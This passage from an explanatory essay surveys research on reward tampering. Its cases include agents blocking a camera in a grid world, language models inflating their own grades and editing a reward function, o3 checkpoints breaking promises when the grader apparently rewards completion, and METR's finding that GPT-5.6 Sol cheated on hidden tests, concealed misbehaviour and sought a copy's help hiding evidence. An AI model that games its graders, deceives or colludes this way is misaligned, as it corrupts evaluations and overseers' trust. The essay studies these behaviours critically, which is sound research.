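An agent can use a rug or a bucket in one action, but the tampering that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied in *MONA* takes a longer sequence of moves. In a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, an agent pushes boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. The episode ends when a camera looking along the bottom row detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can put both in if it first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view.

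The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. Its total is therefore less than 1 with one box and at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 with two, so blocking the camera is the better plan whenever the agent can finish in time.

The reward stays accurate in this task, since two boxes really do fall. By blocking the camera, the agent hides the evidence that should have stopped it after the first box. A leak robot would do something similar if it earned a bonus for each repair and taped over the technician's camera so that it could keep loosening and tightening the same joint.

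Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with PPO, the algorithm that Metoyer used, and plotted the averages of 10 trials. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took exact final rates from the data they released:

| Outcome | Ordinary PPO | PPO with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

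The left-hand column shows that an agent can find a tamper of several steps by trial and error. In the earlier calculation, ten exact actions in a row almost never happened by chance, but on a grid this small many different routes lead to a blocked camera. The agent also practises pushing boxes as part of its ordinary work.

### Removing the payoff from a long plan

MONA, the method in the right-hand column, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA cuts this link and judges each action by

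immediate reward + an overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Pushing a box in front of the camera costs 0.01 immediately. Under ordinary training, the second box eventually makes up for that cost and strengthens the push. Under MONA, the second box strengthens only the action that scores it, and the overseer sees no use in blocking a camera.

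The overseer in this task was very well informed. Farquhar and colleagues solved the game for the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, and used the resulting values as approval. They prove that approval based on an optimal policy's values makes a one-step agent play optimally, because the value of a position already includes the later rewards from optimal play.

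They also added random noise to the approval and let a planning agent look further ahead. The agent that looked one step ahead never learned to block the camera, and blocking became more likely as the planning horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task well without tampering at some horizons.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA removed the motive to block the camera or its agents had just never discovered the trick. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. Failure to discover the trick can't explain this, since the agent began with it.

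They also varied how hard the tampering was by using four translucent boxes and requiring one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes the agent needed, the further ahead it could safely plan. This is good evidence that making sensors harder to tamper with helps, although the test used a planner and so doesn't measure how often a trial-and-error learner would discover the harder forms of tampering.

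MONA does not prevent tampering that takes a single step. Metoyer's reset gives relief as soon as the agent presses it, so a one-step agent would still choose it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the relief. In the basement, MONA might stop a robot from fetching a bag but not from using one already in its hand. MONA also can't guarantee that a short-sighted agent won't create a chance to tamper by accident and then exploit it.

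The approval must also come from the overseer's judgement, not from results. In a separate task with language models, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the resulting score as approval, and reward hacking returned. But an agent trained on the overseer's judgement never learns good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

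A real overseer would have to learn what to approve of. Heath tried this by training one classifier to recognise intended behaviour and another to recognise tampering. The difference between their outputs served as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, so the absence of blocking means little.

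### How much the designers built in

The rewards in these worlds explain most of what the agents did.

| World | Best honest result | Best result with tampering | What the tamper takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-rewriting tile | Ordinary rewards from a dispenser | About 10¹⁶ a step | Reaching one tile |
| Tomatoes and bucket | Some plants usually look dry | Every plant looks watered | Reaching one cell |
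| Faulty tile | 0.9 a step | 1 a step | Reaching one tile |
| Dirt and rugs | Up to 4 in total | 4 in total, sooner | One action for each piece of dirt |
| Boxes and camera | Less than 1 | At least 1.5 | Several pushes |

In every row, tampering would maximise the agent's reward, and the agents generally tampered. This is solid evidence that simple learners can exploit a false reading, but it adds little to the dispute over what trained agents want. Except for the planner in the maze, whose designer made reward its goal, the agents could try tampering and learn from the reward they received. Turner and Byrnes both expect that experience to strengthen tampering. None of these experiments gives a trained agent the chance to tamper in a way it understands but has never tried.

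We also can't infer from these results how often real systems would tamper with their sensors. The experimenters chose to put the bucket, the rug and the camera within the agent's reach, and the 91.5% figure for camera-blocking comes from a 16-cell world with an unguarded camera. To estimate a rate for working robots, researchers would first have to find out how many can reach their own sensors or memory, how much effort faking a report would take, and whether faking would earn more reward than doing the job. Africa and Ting wrote in late 2025 that empirical demonstrations of wireheading remained limited. A demonstration in which nobody had planted the opportunity would be more informative than another grid world designed to include one.

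## Do language models tamper with the measures that train or score them?

The leak robot computes its tension from numbers in its own memory as it works, but a language model usually has no such signal. In training, a program scores what the model writes, and a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The model doesn't have to see its score, and after training it typically runs with no reward. So the objection to tension-reducing agents does not apply directly to language models. Anyone who claims that a model has wireheaded needs to specify which number it raised.

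| Number | Does the model read it while working? | What tampering would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Usually not | Writing something that changes how the program computes the score |
| Test score | Usually not, though the model may know that a score exists | Getting the test to accept an answer that doesn't do the task |
| Reward displayed in the model's input | Yes | Changing the displayed number, as the robot might overwrite a stored need |

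A model can have beliefs about a score it never sees, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about how people train and test AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that had only learned to skip difficult tests could earn the same reward without any such beliefs. Another might cheat because that was the quickest way to finish the task. These different causes can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart takes a carefully designed experiment.

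### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting's proof that faking can dominate honest work came with an experiment on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Africa and Ting trained them on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

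- **Control.** The model answers, and an outside check of the answer sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model answers and then grades itself between 0 and 1, but the outside check still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward.

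In summarization under Selfgrade, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Llama's accuracy under Control was about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as average grade minus average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summarization under Selfgrade. It was still about 0.55 under Honest, where inflating a grade earned nothing. Giving the models control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation, and they would have overrated their summaries anyway.

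Even the 0.55 may exaggerate their overconfidence. The outside check was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. If accuracy under Honest was also about 0.20, the average self-grade was about 0.75, which might be reasonable for summaries that ROUGE scores too low.

The training method explains how grades could rise without the model wanting anything. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, the simple algorithm described earlier, and compared each reward with a running average of recent ones:

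advantage = reward − running average

Suppose the running average is 0.6. If the model writes a poor summary and grades it 0.9, the advantage is 0.3, and the algorithm makes both the summary and the high grade more likely. If it writes a better summary and grades it 0.4, the advantage is −0.2, and both become less likely. The quality of the summary affects the update only if it affects the grade. The model can learn to give high grades without knowing that its grade sets its reward, or even that it has a reward, so this experiment shows a trained habit. High grades were also easy to discover, since a model that already overrates its work gives them from the start.

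Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because honest work is likely to earn the model less. But the cap on grades may explain part of the difference. A grade cannot exceed 1, so average inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20 on average.

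Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting conclude that a model can learn to wirehead without abandoning its task, and suggest that capable models may treat wireheading and the task as separate sources of reward. Under Selfgrade, though, a correct sum earned nothing extra unless the model also graded it higher, so Mistral may have kept a skill it had before training. Africa and Ting add that larger models might resist inflation or inflate more subtly. They also suggest that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't determine its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

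### The bucket in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao gave language models a text version of the tomato world, where standing in a bucket makes every plant look watered. They tested four models for 100 episodes each, with no training on the task. Observed reward counts the plants that look watered, and hidden reward counts the plants that are watered.

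| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the models spent some time in the bucket, but this is only weak evidence that they were seeking reward. The prompt contained the grid, the model's symbol and the available moves, without mentioning tomatoes, a goal or a reward, and the history listed only observations and actions. A model that mistook the bucket for a destination would produce the same gap. The highest observed reward is also far below the maximum of about 55, so none of the models fully exploited the bucket.

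Çağatan and Zhao found a similar misunderstanding in another of their worlds, which tests whether agents resist interruption. The best performer had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it, which made the model look safe. In a boat-racing world, they tested how much stating the goal matters. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the hidden measure without instructions and 21.96 when told to complete laps. The Thinking version scored 48.42 without instructions, so a missing goal explains only part of the poor performance.

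The researchers also trained smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, though not in the tomato world. The boat race rewards models for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but its designers want them to complete laps. The trained models repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off it. This is farming, since every reading is correct. Models of the two largest sizes earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, when completing laps could have earned them about 50 on either measure.

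The models had therefore learned a strategy that earned less than half of the available reward, much as Metoyer's agents did. Çağatan and Zhao trained them with an algorithm that compares four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. If all four use the back-and-forth trick, there is no lap for the algorithm to reinforce. The untrained models performed poorly on every measure and showed no comparable gap, so training produced this behaviour.

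Several attempts to fix this failed. Giving credit for single steps, prompting the models to explore and showing them more of their own history all led to the same strategies. A small entropy bonus made no difference in the worlds that went wrong, and one ten times as large made the models incoherent. An entropy bonus varies individual words, but to find a lap the model has to stick to a different plan for many moves. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures partly to a strong tendency to maximise reward. Their other explanation fits the boat race better. They suggest that the models were competent enough to find a small reward at once and so never came across the larger one.

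### From gaming tasks to editing the reward

Language models can also tamper with the program that scores them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could rewrite its own reward function. It rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

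The rare cases matter because the model had never received reward for editing the function, so experience with easier tricks must have carried over. Their rarity also fits Turner's view that training does not usually make reward the goal. If reward were the model's main goal, and the model could recognize that the function was editable, it should have edited it much more often.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat in training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. They interpret this as the model coming to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

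One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable, so the model can cheat without going against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but that the model may still learn something undesirable. The remedy also leaves the flawed measure in place. In the leak robot's case, the designer would give it permission to bag the sensor, hoping it would at least not learn to deceive the technician.

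### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour to match its beliefs about the grader, whereas a model that cheats out of habit should behave much the same when those beliefs change. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to measure reward-seeking. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, the prompt said that the grader and the user wanted different things, and GPT-5.5 treated this as a test and sided with the user.

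They planted the belief through extra training instead, on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the belief is true. The documents describe what people or graders prefer and not how any AI responds, since a model might otherwise copy the response. For a harmless choice, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, the method works as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes.
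2. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader. The two preferences must conflict because in early trials, when the documents covered only one authority, models assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

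Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already leaned that way, so the extra training may have been too weak.

They then tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from the development of OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices in conflicts among those other three authorities changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

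A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then was given a programming task it couldn't complete without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
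|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rise from 90% to 99% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 59%. On that scale the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern.

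Neither a fixed habit of breaking promises nor a concern only for finishing the task explains this result, because either would have led the model to break promises at similar rates in both conditions. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

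It had also broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. So the documents about completion did not teach it to lie, and its usual behaviour was consistent with already assuming that graders reward completion. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent, whichever behaviour the grader favoured.

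The method comes closer than the grid worlds to the test proposed earlier, in which an agent knows that an action would be rewarded but has never been rewarded for it. The models learned from reading what the grader supposedly favored, and many acted on it without further reward. This supports Turner's later concession about language models, but it doesn't settle his prediction, which concerns interference with the reward signal itself. A model that writes single quotes because the grader favors them does not change how the grader works.

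The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or so that its developers won't modify it. Højmark and colleagues accept that some unnoticed difference between the documents could favour one authority over another.

They applied the same test to two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. For one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after it. Learning to reward hack therefore seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general, but the size of the effect differs greatly between models.

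Someone reading only the models' written reasoning would have missed some of this. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's work on models' internal activity, in which a detector found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it to score.

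### When the reward is in the prompt

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a forum post about the same o3 training run, describes a test in which the model can read a reward signal. The prompt contains an instruction to choose an odd or even number and a hint that the opposite choice earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. The effect remained when the reward field was renamed. Rewording the instructions changed how often the models followed the hint, but the late checkpoint still did so most often.

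The late checkpoint used a hint even when it was written in an obscure programming language that is hard to read. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning, reduced the behaviour but did not end it. In some transcripts, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning about review was a bluff.

Of the language-model cases, this one is most like an agent with a readable tension signal, but the likeness is limited. The leak robot can look up its tension after each action, whereas the model reads a line about what would be rewarded, which it may or may not treat as true. The model also doesn't change that line. To test for wireheading, an experimenter would have to show the model a running score and give it a way to overwrite the score without doing the task.

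Outside such tests, models have to guess what earns reward and can guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. This uncertainty is normal for a language model, whereas a robot would misjudge its own tension only if its memory were faulty.

The released o3 followed the hint less than the late checkpoint did. A commenter on the post suggests that safety training may have removed the drive towards reward or only masked it, and that further reinforcement learning might bring it back. The last suggestion has some support. OpenAI has seen reasoning about reward increase when more capabilities training followed safety training, but it has not studied the effect in depth.

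### Reflexes and pursuit

How far these findings describe models in ordinary use is disputed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, an online post debated in August 2026, distinguishes reflexes instilled by training from flexible pursuit of reward. In the author's experience, Claude Opus tends to make its work look more successful than it is. When a user explains that they dislike this, Opus agrees and then does it again. If Opus were pursuing the user's approval, or even trying to fool a careless judge, the explanation should change its behaviour. The author therefore sees the behaviour as a habit that persists after the reward for it has gone.

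A researcher on the o3 study objected that the evidence for adaptation to graders keeps growing, and that models regularly cheat on everyday programming work. The author replied that they already accepted that models adapt to graders in some settings, but was arguing that models behave differently in others. Much of the disagreement disappears if the answer depends on the setting. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Their honesty result is strong evidence of reward-seeking in programming tasks that resemble training, but little evidence of what happens when someone asks Opus for a progress report.

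Another commenter proposed that a model's best strategy varies with how predictable the grader is. A model may do best by trying to be useful when the grader applies a long list of standards, but it does better by aiming directly for the score when the checks are easy to predict, as with a set of automatic tests. If this is right, designers could reduce gaming by making graders harder to predict, although this would not give the model the goal of doing the work well.

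Some goals other than reward would also make a model cater to its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same reasons favour several similar goals. For example, a model might want to be the version that its developers deploy, and so try to score well in training. A test that changed the model's beliefs about the grader would probably not distinguish it from a model that wanted the score itself.

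### When cheating distorts the measurement

Cheating is now common enough to disrupt attempts to measure what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual software. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

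| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR regards none of these estimates as robust. Leaving out the attempts is no solution, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. A tampered sensor causes the same trouble in the basement, where the technician can no longer tell from the readings whether the robot is good at fixing leaks. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

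These figures don't show why the model cheated. It may have interpreted the task as passing the tests, or it may have carried over habits from training on similar tasks. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating. It also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely in those cases. But a model might hide a forbidden short cut whether its goal was the score itself or just finishing the task.

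In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises a later inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. It found that OpenAI agents had worked together for days to get a test's scorer to accept cheats. An effort that long and varied is hard to explain as a simple reflex. It shows that the agents were persistently aiming for a passing verdict, though perhaps only because that verdict marked the task as complete.

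METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because its developers had caught and reported the problem. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The rate of detected cheating is itself a sensor report, and a model that has information about how people monitor it may be able to lower that rate without cheating less.
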